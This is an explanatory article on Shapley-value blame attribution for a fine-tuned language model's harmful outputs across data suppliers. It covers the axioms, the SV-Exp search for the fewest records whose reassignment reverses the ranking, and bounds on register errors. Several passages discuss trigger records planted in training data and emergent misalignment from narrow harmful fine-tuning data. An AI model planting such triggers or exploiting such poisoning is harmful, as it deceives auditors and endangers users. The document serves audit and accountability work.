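# Can small changes in training data reverse Shapley-based blame for an AI model's behaviour?

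## What does it mean to give training data a Shapley share of the blame?

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of the group that produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. Since 2019, machine learning researchers have applied it to training data, mostly to work out how much each patient's, hospital's or company's data improved a model. The same calculation can divide responsibility for something bad that a model does among the people and organisations whose data went into it.

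Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further) on data from several suppliers, and the model now gives dangerous medical advice. An auditor has to say whose data did most to produce that advice, so she computes each supplier's share of the blame. Her calculation relies on a register of who supplied which document, and the register may contain errors. If correcting a few entries would give a different supplier the largest share, her finding is much weaker than it looks.

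Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, consider how an audit could determine which stage of a model's development, such as pretraining or fine-tuning, introduced a harmful racial bias. They define a stage's responsibility by how the model would have behaved without that stage's updates. The same definition can apply to data suppliers, with a supplier's data in place of a training stage. But suppliers' data interact, so the effect of removing one supplier depends on which other suppliers remain.

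### Suppliers, coalitions and the utility function

A *record* is one training example, such as a document, a conversation or a table row. A *supplier* is the person, company or source to which the auditor assigns a set of records. The *provenance* of a record is its documented origin, including who supplied it. A *coalition* is any subset of the suppliers, and for each coalition one could train a model on only those suppliers' data.

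The *utility function*, written U, gives every coalition a number. In most of the literature, this number measures quality. For classification tasks, Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, follow the usual practice of training a model on the coalition's data and recording its accuracy on held-out examples. The auditor would train the model in the same way but record something else, such as the fraction of medical questions on which it gives dangerous advice.

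The theory allows this substitution. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys research that defines utility as a model's performance score and research that defines it as the model's outputs, when the aim is to explain those outputs. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which deals with people whose images train text-to-image models, defines utility over a collection of generated outputs rather than a single one. A rate of harmful behaviour is also a property of many outputs together.

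### The formula and a four-record example

With n suppliers, the Shapley value of supplier i is

$$\varphi_i(U)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-U(P_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

Here π runs over all n! orders in which the suppliers could join, and the set P contains the suppliers who come before i in the order π. The bracket is i's *marginal contribution*, which is the change in utility when i's data are added to those of the earlier suppliers. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over all the orders. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, imagine someone collecting all the users' data in a random order and paying each user for what their data add to the data already collected. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described the value as a player's "expected marginal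 worth to a coalition formed at random". Averaging over all the orders ensures that nobody gains or loses by coming first, and the orders have nothing to do with the sequence in which the developer actually gathered the data or fed them to the model.

A small case shows how this works. Suppose four records in the training data contain a trigger for some harmful behaviour, and the behaviour appears once the pool holds at least three of them. Supplier A provided two of these records, B one and C one. Let U be 1 if the model shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. (Real models seldom switch so cleanly, but the clean switch keeps the sums short.) Three suppliers can join in six orders:

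| Join order | Trigger records in the pool after each arrival | Supplier whose arrival produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 3, 4 | B |
| A, C, B | 2, 3, 4 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |

In each order, one supplier has a marginal contribution of 1 and the other two have 0. A's contribution is 1 in four of the six orders, B's in one and C's in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

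A supplied half of the trigger records but receives two thirds of the blame, because the Shapley share depends on who can complete a harmful set with whom. A can do so with either B or C, but B and C cannot do so without A. Shapley's 1967 paper describes the same game as a market in which one trader owns a left glove, two traders each own a right glove, and only a pair is worth money. If a pair sells for a dollar, each owner of a right glove gets 0.167 of that dollar and the owner of the left glove gets the rest.

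Shares can be far less proportional to quantities than this. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) describes a 100-seat parliament in which passing a law takes 51 votes. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds five, and three hold one each. The party with five seats receives a third of the total, the same as each party with 46, because any two of these three parties make a majority. The single-seat parties receive nothing. If a harmful behaviour needed 51 trigger records out of 100, a supplier of five of them could carry as much blame as a supplier of 46.

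### What the four axioms mean for blame

Averaging over join orders may look like one arbitrary choice among many. The main argument for it is a theorem. Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms, and that this rule is the average above. Textbooks usually give four axioms. (Shapley's original list had three, as Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, sets out, with the condition on null players folded into efficiency.)

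*Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the whole. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) applies Shapley's conditions to groups of agents who jointly cause a bad outcome, and requires all of the group's blame to be divided among its members. Authors commonly assume that a coalition with no data has a utility of zero, but a language model under audit may misbehave before it has seen any supplier's records. If the original model gives dangerous advice on 3% of questions and the fine-tuned model on 20%, the suppliers' shares add up to 17 percentage points, and the original 3 points are not assigned to any supplier.

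*Symmetry* requires that two suppliers get equal blame if adding either one to any coalition that contains neither would change the utility by the same amount. B and C in the example meet this condition. Jia and colleagues say that the names of the participants should play no role. A large company and a single volunteer who sent in equivalent data therefore get the same score.

The *null player* axiom gives zero to a supplier whose data do not change the utility of any coalition they join. This condition is strict. In the example, B's record makes no difference to the finished model, since A and C already hold three trigger records between them. But it changes the utility when B joins A alone, so B is not a null player and receives 1/6.

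Finally, *linearity* concerns audits that measure several harms. If the auditor adds a rate of dangerous medical advice to a rate of dangerous legal advice, a supplier's share of the sum must equal the sum of its two shares. If she weights the two rates, the same weights apply to the shares. Serrano finds less moral content in this axiom than in the others and regards it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. It is at least convenient for an auditor, because it lets her break an average over many test questions into shares for each question.

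The four-record example also shows why the axioms leave room for only one answer. One can write its utility function as a sum of simpler ones, each equal to 1 when a certain set of suppliers is present and 0 otherwise:

$$U = u_{AB} + u_{AC} - u_{ABC}$$

The last term is subtracted because the other two each equal 1 when all three suppliers have joined, which would otherwise bring the total to 2. In each simple game, the axioms determine every supplier's share. Suppliers outside the set are null players and get zero, those inside are interchangeable and get equal shares, and the shares add up to 1. A and B each get 1/2 from the first term, A and C each get 1/2 from the second, and all three get 1/3 from the last. By linearity, we can combine these shares with the same signs as the terms, so A receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, while B and C each receive 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Every utility function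 breaks down into such pieces, so the same argument works in general.

The theorem concerns a rule for all possible games, whereas the auditor has only one. One game is enough, because Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms single out its Shapley value even if they are applied only to games built from its own subgames. Serrano reports a 1985 result by Peyton Young that gives the same rule after replacing the linearity and null player conditions with the requirement that a player's share depend only on that player's marginal contributions.

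A uniqueness theorem is only as persuasive as its axioms, though, and other lists of axioms are possible. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proves a version of the theorem for agents whose decisions jointly lead to a poor result, then shows that the Shapley value fails two further conditions the paper considers for blame. Efficiency is disputed as well. Wang and Jia point out that many uses of data scores, such as finding bad records, need only the ranking, which stays the same whatever the shares add up to. An auditor who only wants to know which supplier ranks highest could also do without efficiency, but one who has to divide a bill for damages needs the shares to add up to the total.

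### How the rule came to training data

Older ways of scoring data compare the full training set with a slightly smaller one. *Leave-one-out* is the plainest of them: remove one participant, train again, and record the drop in utility,

$$U(N)-U(N\setminus\{i\})$$

where N is the set of all participants. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, traces the method to work by Cook in 1977.

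In the four-record example, leave-one-out gives A a score of 1, because removing A's records leaves two trigger records and the behaviour disappears. B and C each score 0, because removing either supplier leaves three trigger records and the behaviour stays. Leave-one-out ranks A highest, as the Shapley value does, but it assigns no blame to B or C, even though A's records could not have produced the behaviour without one of theirs. If we score individual records instead of suppliers, removing any one of the four trigger records leaves three, so every record scores 0 and the behaviour appears to have no source. The opposite failure occurs when every participant is essential. Each participant's marginal contribution to the full group is then 1, so the contributions add up to more than the 1 there is to divide. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, use that case to explain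 why these contributions cannot serve as shares. If the behaviour had needed all four trigger records, A, B and C would each have scored 1.

Two groups applied the Shapley value to this problem in 2019, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits both as pioneers. Jia and colleagues were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the money would go back to the patients. To decide how to divide it, Jia and colleagues proposed treating each contributor as a player and the usefulness of the pooled data as the payoff.

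Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, named the method Data Shapley and tried it on several datasets. In one experiment they mixed in wrongly labelled examples and inspected the data from the lowest value upwards. They found the mislabelled examples early, and sooner than with leave-one-out. In another they valued 22 British health centres by what their patients' data contributed to predicting cancer. For colon cancer, with 3,180 patients in the training data, the Nottingham centre received a clearly negative value, meaning that adding its patients made the predictions worse on average. They suspected that the centre's patients were unusual. Age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham they found no significant age difference between healthy and diagnosed patients.

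Their theoretical case against leave-one-out was less sound than their experiments. They wrote that it violates their conditions for equitable valuation, but it meets all three conditions they list, which are symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom. Wang and Jia place it, together with the Shapley value, in the family of *semivalues*, rules that must satisfy every Shapley axiom except efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the total. Leave-one-out does not guarantee efficiency, and the Shapley value is unique only when efficiency is also required.

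The health centres also show that the participants need not be individual records. Ghorbani and Zou let a data source be a single example or a set of examples, and Lin and colleagues found studies of both kinds. For an auditor who has to name a supplier, the supplier is the obvious participant. She could equally score every record, but the two methods can give different results. With records as participants, symmetry gives each of the four trigger records 1/4, so A's two records total 1/2, rather than the 2/3 A receives when suppliers are the participants.

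### From credit to blame

When utility measures accuracy, a high share reflects well on the supplier. When it measures the rate of a harmful behaviour, a high share means blame and a negative share means credit. Suppose a model trained only on A's data gives dangerous advice on 60% of questions. A model trained only on supplier D's careful medical conversations never does, and a model trained on both does so on 20%. If A joins first, A adds 60 points and D removes 40. If D joins first, D adds nothing and A adds 20. Averaging over the two orders gives A a share of 40 points and D a share of −20, which add up to the finished model's 20%.

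A's share here is twice the harm that the finished model does. The arithmetic is correct, because D's data suppress part of the harm that A's data cause. But when some data are protective, one cannot read Shapley values as percentages of the blame. The example also shows that adding data does not always increase utility.

This last point separates blame from much of the work on credit. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (Si and Pei, 2024) studies how few records must move from one data owner to another to reverse the owners' order, and it assumes that adding data never lowers utility. That assumption is reasonable for credit because a user can leave out data that hurt the model, so the value of a dataset is the best result that any part of it allows. The same reasoning doesn't work for blame, because the auditor has to explain the model that the developer trained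 on all the data. The highest rate of harm that any part of the data could produce describes the worst model someone might have trained. In the example, that rate would be 60%, with no benefit from D's contribution.

If the auditor measured the rate of safe answers instead of the rate of harmful ones, every supplier's value would keep its size and change its sign, because each marginal contribution would. The supplier with the most blame therefore has the least credit for safety. Blame has no such relation to credit for accuracy, since a supplier's data can make a model both better at diagnosis and more likely to give reckless advice. Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of a piece of data depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data, and a share of blame also depends on all three.

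A Shapley share is also blame only in a limited sense. In psychological theories of how people judge wrongdoing, intention and control matter as well as causation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on these theories to separate causal involvement from responsibility, and responsibility from blame. The Shapley value does not account for intention, so under the symmetry axiom a supplier who planted trigger records on purpose would get the same score as one who copied identical records from the web without reading them. An auditor can use a high share to decide where to start asking about knowledge and negligence, but needs other evidence to answer those questions.

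### Influence functions and retraining tests

*Training data attribution* methods score how much particular training data contributed to a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues list game theory, influence functions and repeated retraining among the approaches. They add that most of these methods describe the average model expected from a dataset, while an audit usually concerns one particular model.

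Computing Shapley values requires training a separate model for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each new participant. An *influence function* avoids this retraining by using the finished model's gradients to estimate how its behaviour would change if one record had slightly more or less weight in training. Gradients measure how the model's errors respond to small changes in its parameters. Jia and colleagues used influence functions to approximate Shapley values and acknowledged that the resulting estimates carry no guarantee on their error. Because the method starts from the model trained on all the data, it has the same limitation as leave-one-out. In the four-record example, an influence function that correctly predicted the effect of removing any single trigger record would return zero for each of them.

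A *retraining test* checks an attribution by removing the blamed data, training the model again and measuring whether the behaviour changes. Ghorbani and Zou ran an early version on models that predict breast and skin cancer, with accuracy as the outcome. They deleted patients' data one patient at a time, starting with the most valuable, and trained a new model after each deletion. They found that these patients were crucial to the predictions. Deleting the least valuable patients first improved the predictions.

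Such a test shows that the removed data mattered, which a score alone cannot show, but it does not confirm a ranking. In the four-record example, the behaviour disappears when the auditor removes A's data. It also disappears when she removes B's and C's data together, because A's two records alone don't reach the threshold. An attribution that assigned all the blame to B and C would therefore pass the test as well as the Shapley value does.

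## How few records must change hands to reverse the blame?

In the four-record example, reassigning one record is enough to reverse the blame. Supplier A provided two of the trigger records, B one and C one, and the harmful behaviour appears once the pool holds three. A's Shapley value is 2/3, and B's and C's are 1/6 each. If the auditor discovers that one of A's two records actually came from B, the corrected register gives A one trigger record and B two. B's value is then 2/3 and A's is 1/6, while C's is still 1/6.

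The correction does nothing to the model. The developer trained it on the same four records, and it behaves exactly as before. Only the smaller pools behind the Shapley calculation are different:

| Coalition | Trigger records before | Trigger records after | Harmful behaviour before | Harmful behaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| B | 1 | 2 | no | no |
| C | 1 | 1 | no | no |
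| A and B | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| A and C | 3 | 2 | yes | no |
| B and C | 2 | 3 | no | yes |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |

A ranking based on four records and a sharp threshold is unusually fragile. Si and Pei asked how many records must change hands to reverse a ranking with real data, and believe they were the first to do so. They were interested in data markets, where a supplier may want to know why another supplier earns more.

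### The smallest reversing set

Take two suppliers, A with the higher Shapley value and B with the lower. Si and Pei look for the smallest set T of A's records whose transfer to B puts B ahead:

$$\min_{T\subseteq A}|T|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varphi_{A\setminus T}<\varphi_{B\cup T}$$

Both values are calculated after the transfer, with every other supplier's data unchanged. A tie does not count as a reversal. The paper calls T a counterfactual explanation because A would not have been ahead without those records. It compares the suppliers to two sports teams, one of which usually wins. A small T corresponds to a winning team that depends on a star player, and a large T to one that is better all round.

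An auditor can read the size of T as the smallest number of B's records that, if wrongly credited to A in the register, could put the two suppliers in the wrong order. This is a worst case, because T consists of the records that do most to reverse the ranking. The same number of errors scattered at random among A's records would often leave the order unchanged.

### A formula for the gap

To check a candidate transfer, one has to know whether the gap between the two suppliers' values has become negative. One way is to estimate both values and subtract, but then the errors in both estimates affect the result. Si and Pei calculate the gap directly, with a formula they adapt from Jia and colleagues:

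$$\varphi_A-\varphi_B=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{A,B\}}\frac{1}{(|S|+1)\binom{n-1}{|S|+1}}\Big[U(S\cup\{A\})-U(S\cup\{B\})\Big]$$

Here S runs over all coalitions of the other suppliers, including the empty one. For each S, one trains a model on the data of S and A and another on the data of S and B, then takes the difference in their utilities. The gap is a weighted average of these differences. Each possible size of S, from 0 to n − 2, has a total weight of 1/(n − 1), split equally among the coalitions of that size.

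With three suppliers, S is either empty or contains only C, and each case has a weight of 1/2. In the four-record example, the difference is 0 when S is empty, because neither A nor B produces the behaviour alone. It is 1 when S contains C, because A produces the behaviour together with C and B does not. So the gap is 1/2, which matches 2/3 − 1/6. After the transfer, the difference when S contains C is −1, and the gap is −1/2.

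The formula omits coalitions that contain both A and B, because they add the same amount to both suppliers' values and cancel out in the subtraction. The finished model was trained on data from one of these coalitions. Its rate of harmful behaviour determines the total blame divided among all the suppliers, but not whether A or B gets more. That depends entirely on models trained without one of them, which the developer probably never built.

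### Why an exact search is slow

The exact method tries each of A's records alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on, stopping at the first set that reverses the order. If A has 30 records, there are more than a billion possible sets, and the method must recalculate the gap for each one it tries.

Si and Pei show that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof sketch starts from one of these, the set cover problem, where the task is to choose the fewest sets from a collection so that together they include every item on a list.

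The proof turns each set in a set cover problem into a record, gives all the records to A and leaves B with none. A pool of records has no utility until it covers the whole list, and after that, smaller pools have higher utility. With only two suppliers, the gap between their Shapley values is the utility of A's data minus the utility of B's. Moving the fewest records that put B ahead means giving B the smallest cover, so a method that always finds the smallest reversing set would also solve set cover.

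The sketch's utility falls when a redundant record joins a cover, although the paper assumes elsewhere that adding data never lowers utility. A small change fixes this and preserves the conclusion. The utility becomes 1 for a pool that covers the list and 0 for any other pool, and the list gains one item that only one extra record covers. More data can then never lower the utility. A and B cannot both have a cover, because only one of them can have the extra record, so B overtakes A exactly when B receives a complete cover. This version also resembles some questions of blame, since it describes a behaviour that appears only when the data supply several ingredients together.

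NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. It leaves open whether the search is hard for the data an auditor is likely to meet.

### How SV-Exp works

SV-Exp is Si and Pei's faster, approximate method. It moves one record at a time from A to B, always choosing the record that seems to help most, and stops when B is ahead. This is a greedy method, meaning that it takes the best next step without planning further.

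The algorithm ranks records by their *power*, which is B's value minus A's value after the record has moved from A to B. Moving a single record with positive power is therefore enough to reverse the order. In the four-record example, each of A's two records has a power of 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. The method also allows suppliers to hold copies of the same record. If B already has a copy, the move takes the record away from A but gives B nothing new.

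With 15 suppliers, calculating a single power exactly would mean comparing A and B across 8,192 coalitions of the other 13. SV-Exp instead samples orders in which the suppliers could join. For each order, it trains two models on the data of the suppliers who come before both A and B. One model is also trained on B's data, including the record in question, and the other on A's data without that record. SV-Exp then takes a weighted average of the differences in utility between the two models. The weights are needed because, in a random order, few suppliers come before both A and B more often than many do. The estimate is correct on average.

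A may have hundreds of records, and most of them have no chance of ranking first. To avoid measuring all of them precisely, SV-Exp uses *Thompson sampling*, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among options of uncertain quality:

1. It makes a rough estimate of every record's power from a small number of join orders.
2. It represents each power by a bell curve centred on the current estimate, with a wider curve where the estimate is less certain.
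3. It draws one random number from each curve and spends the next batch of join orders on the record with the highest draw. Records with high estimates win often, but a record with a vague estimate also gets a chance.
4. It repeats the draw until it knows the leading record's power precisely enough, for example to within a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.01.
5. It moves that record to B and estimates the gap again. If B is not yet ahead, it starts another round with A's remaining records.

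Choosing the best single record at each step can fail when some records matter only in combination. Suppose there are two suppliers, A and B, and B has no harmful data. A has three trigger records, any two of which are enough to raise the rate of dangerous advice by 10 points. A also has two careless records, each of which raises the rate by 3 points regardless of what else is in the pool. Together, A's records raise the rate by 16 points.

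Moving only one trigger record changes nothing, because A still has two and B has only one. A greedy search therefore moves the two careless records first, which leaves A at 10 points and B at 6. It then moves one trigger record, again without effect, and then a second, which puts B ahead. This takes four transfers, but two would have been enough, because moving only two trigger records puts B at 10 points and A at 6.

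### Results on the breast cancer data

Si and Pei ran their main experiments on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, a table of tumour measurements with 455 training records and 63 test records. They used two utilities, both based on how well a model performs on the test records. The models were kernel density estimation, which estimates how common different combinations of measurements are, and logistic regression, a simple method for predicting which of two classes a case belongs to.

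The suppliers were artificial. Each received a random number of records between 1 and 455, drawn from the whole training set. With 50 trials for each number of suppliers, SV-Exp found reversing sets of the following sizes:

| Suppliers | Mean, density estimation | Mean, logistic regression | Standard deviation, density estimation | Standard deviation, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.63 | 7.02 | 6.31 | 10.80 |
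| 6 | 2.92 | 5.40 | 6.48 | 8.83 |
| 9 | 2.37 | 5.22 | 4.34 | 13.31 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 3.55 | 2.09 | 2.73 |
| 15 | 1.68 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 4.38 |

These numbers are small, since suppliers held about 228 records on average and seven records are roughly 3% of that. In nine of the ten settings, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since a reversing set contains at least one record, this suggests that most sets were very small and a few were much larger. SV-Exp found some with as many as 90 records. By contrast, when B had more records than A but a lower value, the order often reversed very easily, because one or two influential records could account for A's lead.

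The way the experiment distributed records may have made reversals easier than they would be in an audit. Each of the 15 suppliers held about half of the training set on average, so a typical record belonged to seven or eight of them, whereas a provenance register would normally assign each record to one supplier. Suppliers that share so much data are likely to have similar Shapley values, and a small gap takes few records to close.

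The averages also seem to fall as the number of suppliers grows, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. If all 50 trials counted, the drop from 2.63 to 1.68 is about one standard error, and the drop from 7.02 to 4.06 is less than two. Si and Pei expected a fall because each supplier contributes less when there are many others.

Contributions do shrink in this way. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for smooth utilities, a fixed dataset's Shapley value typically shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n as the number n of suppliers drawn from a common population grows. But smaller values do not by themselves make reversing sets smaller. In the paper's approximation, a supplier's value is a sum of contributions from its records, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as n grows. The gap between two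 suppliers and the effect of moving a record both shrink by this same factor, so the number of records needed to reverse the blame stays the same. If the fall in the table is real, it must have another cause, such as overlap between suppliers or interactions that the approximation leaves out.

In another experiment, Si and Pei gave nine suppliers very unequal amounts of data, to imitate a market with a few large suppliers and many small ones. When A held more than half of the training set and B held a single record, SV-Exp needed to move almost 16 records on average. It needed more records to reverse an 81-to-1 imbalance than a 243-to-3 one. Si and Pei attribute this to diminishing returns, since three records give a supplier much more power than one, but 243 are not much better than 81. They also warn that the results are very sensitive to which records each supplier has.

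### How close SV-Exp gets to the smallest set

To compare SV-Exp with an exact search, Si and Pei cut the data to 40 training records, 10 test records and three suppliers. They also tested a Monte Carlo baseline, which tries sets in the same order as the exact search but estimates the gap from sampled join orders. They ran 50 trials for each utility.

| Utility | Exact search: mean size | Monte Carlo baseline: mean size | SV-Exp: mean size | Overlap of SV-Exp with exact search |
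|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimation | 2.50 | 2.14 | 4.20 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | 2.83 | 2.60 | 3.36 | 0.41 |

SV-Exp's sets were on average 68% larger than necessary for density estimation and 19% larger for logistic regression. The baseline's sets were on average smaller than the true minimum, so some of them did not reverse the order. Sampling error had made the gap look negative before it was.

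The overlap, which is the number of records in both sets divided by the number in either, is low at 0.32 and 0.41. This is partly because SV-Exp's sets are larger. Ties may explain more, since several different sets can be equally small. In the four-record example, either of A's two records is enough to reverse the order, so two searches could both be right and still have an overlap of zero. The baseline's overlap with the exact search was about 0.9, but the baseline goes through the sets in the same order as the exact search, so it tends to settle ties the same way. Even so, the particular records that SV-Exp returns shouldn't be treated as *the* records responsible for A's lead.

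An exact search of the full dataset would take too long, so Si and Pei checked each result by re-estimating the gap after the transfer. SV-Exp's sets passed this check in 96% to 100% of trials with density estimation and in 86% to 98% with logistic regression. The baseline's success rate with logistic regression fell to 67% when there were 15 suppliers. These rates exclude runs that exceeded the two-hour limit. The check is also an estimate, so it could give the wrong sign when the gap is close to zero.

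### Similar values, different reversing sets

In the hotel experiment, which used real groups of records, Si and Pei trained a logistic regression on 800 of 1,000 hotel reservations to predict cancellations, and treated each month's bookings as a supplier. January had the lowest Shapley value, 0.71. March and April had similar values, 1.67 and 1.78, and similar numbers of records, 52 and 45. Yet SV-Exp had to move an average of 19% of March's records (about 10) before March fell below January, and 54% of April's (about 24) before April did.

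They suggest that April was harder to overtake because its bookings were less like January's. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how much two distributions differ, was 6.52 between January and April and 3.24 between January and March. This fits their explanation, but comparing only two months is a weak test of it.

The contrast may also be smaller than the averages imply. SV-Exp's sets for April ranged from 13 to 40 records across runs. If the set of 13 really reversed the order, the smallest reversing set for April has at most 13 records. The averages of 10 and 24 would then reflect how hard April's data was to search more than how secure its lead was. For May, SV-Exp chose the same 18 records every time, though a greedy search can make the same unnecessary moves in every run.

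The items that reverse a ranking need not be the ones that look most important individually. Si and Pei divided the columns of a table of Boston house-price data, rather than its rows, among three suppliers. One supplier had social measures, such as the crime rate, and another had the number of rooms and the age of the buildings. In a regression on all the columns, the social measures with the largest coefficients were the proportion of lower-status residents and the crime rate. SV-Exp reversed the order by moving the proportion of lower-status residents and the pupil–teacher ratio. Moving the crime rate instead of the pupil–teacher ratio would have added less, because the crime rate was more closely correlated with the proportion of lower-status residents.

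### When no transfer can reverse the blame

Si and Pei prove that a reversing set always exists if adding data never lowers utility. Under that condition no supplier can have a negative value, so A, whose value is higher than B's, must have a positive one. This means A's records improve at least one coalition. If A gives all its records to B, A's value falls to zero. B then has A's records as well as its own, so it can make at least the same improvement, and its value is positive and higher than A's. The smallest reversing set is therefore no larger than A's whole dataset.

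The proof does not apply to rates of harmful behaviour, because some data reduce them. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on 10% of questions before fine-tuning. A has one record, which raises the rate by 1 percentage point, and B has one record, which lowers it by 5. The effects add up, so A's value is 1 and B's is −5. If A transfers its record to B, A's value becomes 0 and B's becomes −4. A still has the higher value, and it has no records left to transfer.

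The finished model in this example gives dangerous advice on 6% of questions, so it is safer than the original. With two suppliers, a reversing set always exists when fine-tuning has made the model more harmful, because giving all of A's records to B leaves B with the whole increase and A with none of it. With more suppliers, there may be no reversing set even when fine-tuning has made the model more harmful. For example, adding a supplier C whose data raise the rate by 10 points brings the finished model to 16%, but A's and B's values don't change and A still cannot fall below B.

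If no reversing set exists, an auditor can be reassured that however many of B's records the register wrongly credited to A, correcting them would not put B above A. But the register could also have wrongly credited A's records to B. If B's protective record really came from A, then A's value is −4 and B's is 0, so B has the higher value.

Si and Pei consider only transfers from A to B. That is enough under their assumption, because moving data from B to A could only widen A's lead. A search for reversals of blame would have to cover transfers in both directions and would need a way to report failure. Their Monte Carlo baseline returns all of A's records if no smaller set works, and SV-Exp continues until the order reverses. If the utility were a harm rate, the baseline could return a set that doesn't reverse the order, and SV-Exp could run out of records.

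They also propose a variant that deletes records from A instead of transferring them, and say that, at worst, deleting all of A's records always reverses the blame. Deletion changes the pooled data and therefore the finished model, so it does not represent an error in the register. It also fails in the example above, because deleting A's record leaves A at 0 and B at −5. It can fail even when the utility measures performance, because deleting all of A's records produces a tie at zero if B's data are useless.

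Some evidence from language models suggests that more harmful data need not mean more harm. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. They scored harmful training examples by estimated influence and used the scores to choose which to remove. Depending on the choice, the misalignment became substantially stronger or weaker. They did not compute Shapley values, but if removing harmful examples can make a model worse, Si and Pei's assumption is unsafe even for a dataset of only bad advice.

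### Later work and the missing test on harmful behaviour

Si and Pei's experiments all used small tables and simple models, and the utility was always a measure of performance. They name scale as the main limitation of SV-Exp, which must train two new models for every join order it samples. If A had 200 records and the first rough estimate used ten join orders for each, SV-Exp would train 4,000 models before moving any records. They expect it to scale poorly to large datasets and to neural networks for images, and training a large language model takes far more computation than either.

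Few researchers seem to have taken up the problem. A 2026 index of the main database conferences lists four papers that cite Si and Pei. Judging by their titles, these are about surveying, computing or approximating Shapley values. One is the survey by Lin and colleagues, who cite no other work for this way of interpreting Shapley values and link its limited use to the extra computation it requires.

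Pei has since co-written *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which aims to reduce that computation. It starts from the observation that a model's prediction for one test case may depend on only a small part of the training data. In a nearest-neighbour model, for example, the prediction depends on the most similar records. The method ignores coalitions that differ only in irrelevant records, trains a model once on each remaining subset and reuses the result. This could help a search for reversing sets, which evaluates many almost identical pools. Pei and his co-authors tested the method on nearest-neighbour models, support vector machines, decision trees and graph neural networks, and caution that not every kind of model has this local structure.

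The closest application to language models is *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), in which Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues computed Shapley values for nine sources of preference data. This data consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They mention that one use of such values is to identify the sources responsible for undesirable behaviour, but their own utilities were scores from three models that rate answer quality. Their method trains one model per source and combines the results to approximate every coalition, so testing a transfer between two sources would mean retraining only those two sources' models. They did not search for reversals, and apparently no one has published a search for the smallest reversing set with a language model's rate of harmful behaviour as the utility.

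## What decides whether a small change is enough?

Searching for the smallest reversing set is slow, but an auditor can sometimes rule out a small one without searching. If she knows the gap between the two suppliers and the most that any single record can change the utility, she can calculate a number of register errors that cannot reverse the ranking, whichever records they involve.

### A guarantee from the gap formula

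The guarantee follows from Si and Pei's gap formula in a few steps. Let b be the largest change in utility that adding or removing one record can cause in any pool of data. The gap is a weighted average of the differences

$$U(S\cup\{A\})-U(S\cup\{B\})$$

over all coalitions S of the other suppliers. Transferring a record from A to B removes it from the first pool and adds it to the second. Each utility changes by at most b, so each difference changes by at most 2b. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the average can't change by more than 2b either. After k transfers, the gap has changed by at most 2kb, and B cannot overtake A as long as

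$$k<\frac{\varphi_A-\varphi_B}{2b}$$

If k is exactly equal to the right-hand side, the worst possible result is a tie.

Deleting a record from A changes only the first pool, so each deletion changes the gap by at most b, and the limit doubles to gap/b. The same limit applies when a record moves between A and a third supplier C. If S contains C, the first pool has the record before and after the move, so only the second pool changes. Otherwise, only the first pool changes.

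This argument holds even when more data does not raise the utility. It therefore works for rates of harmful behaviour, where a reversing set may not exist, and for transfers in either direction between A and B.

b is hard to find. A rate always lies between 0 and 1, so b is at most 1, but that value is too large to guarantee anything. If the auditor tests some records in some pools, she learns only that b is at least as large as the biggest change she sees. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) studies how to publish data values without exposing any one person's record, which requires a similar worst-case limit. It points out that rare coalitions can cause large jumps in utility even when a record's average contribution is small. To use the guarantee, the auditor needs a mathematical argument about the training method or an assumption she is willing to defend.

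### The same gap with one strong record

Suppose A has 60 records and B has 20, and each record adds 0.01 to the rate of dangerous advice regardless of what else is in the pool. The effects add up, so A's Shapley value is 0.60, B's is 0.20 and the gap is 0.40. Since b is 0.01, the limit for transfers is 0.40/0.02 = 20. Twenty transfers leave both suppliers with 40 records and a tie, and the twenty-first puts B ahead. If A's records are deleted instead, the tie comes after 40 deletions and the reversal after 41, so the guarantee could not be stronger in this example.

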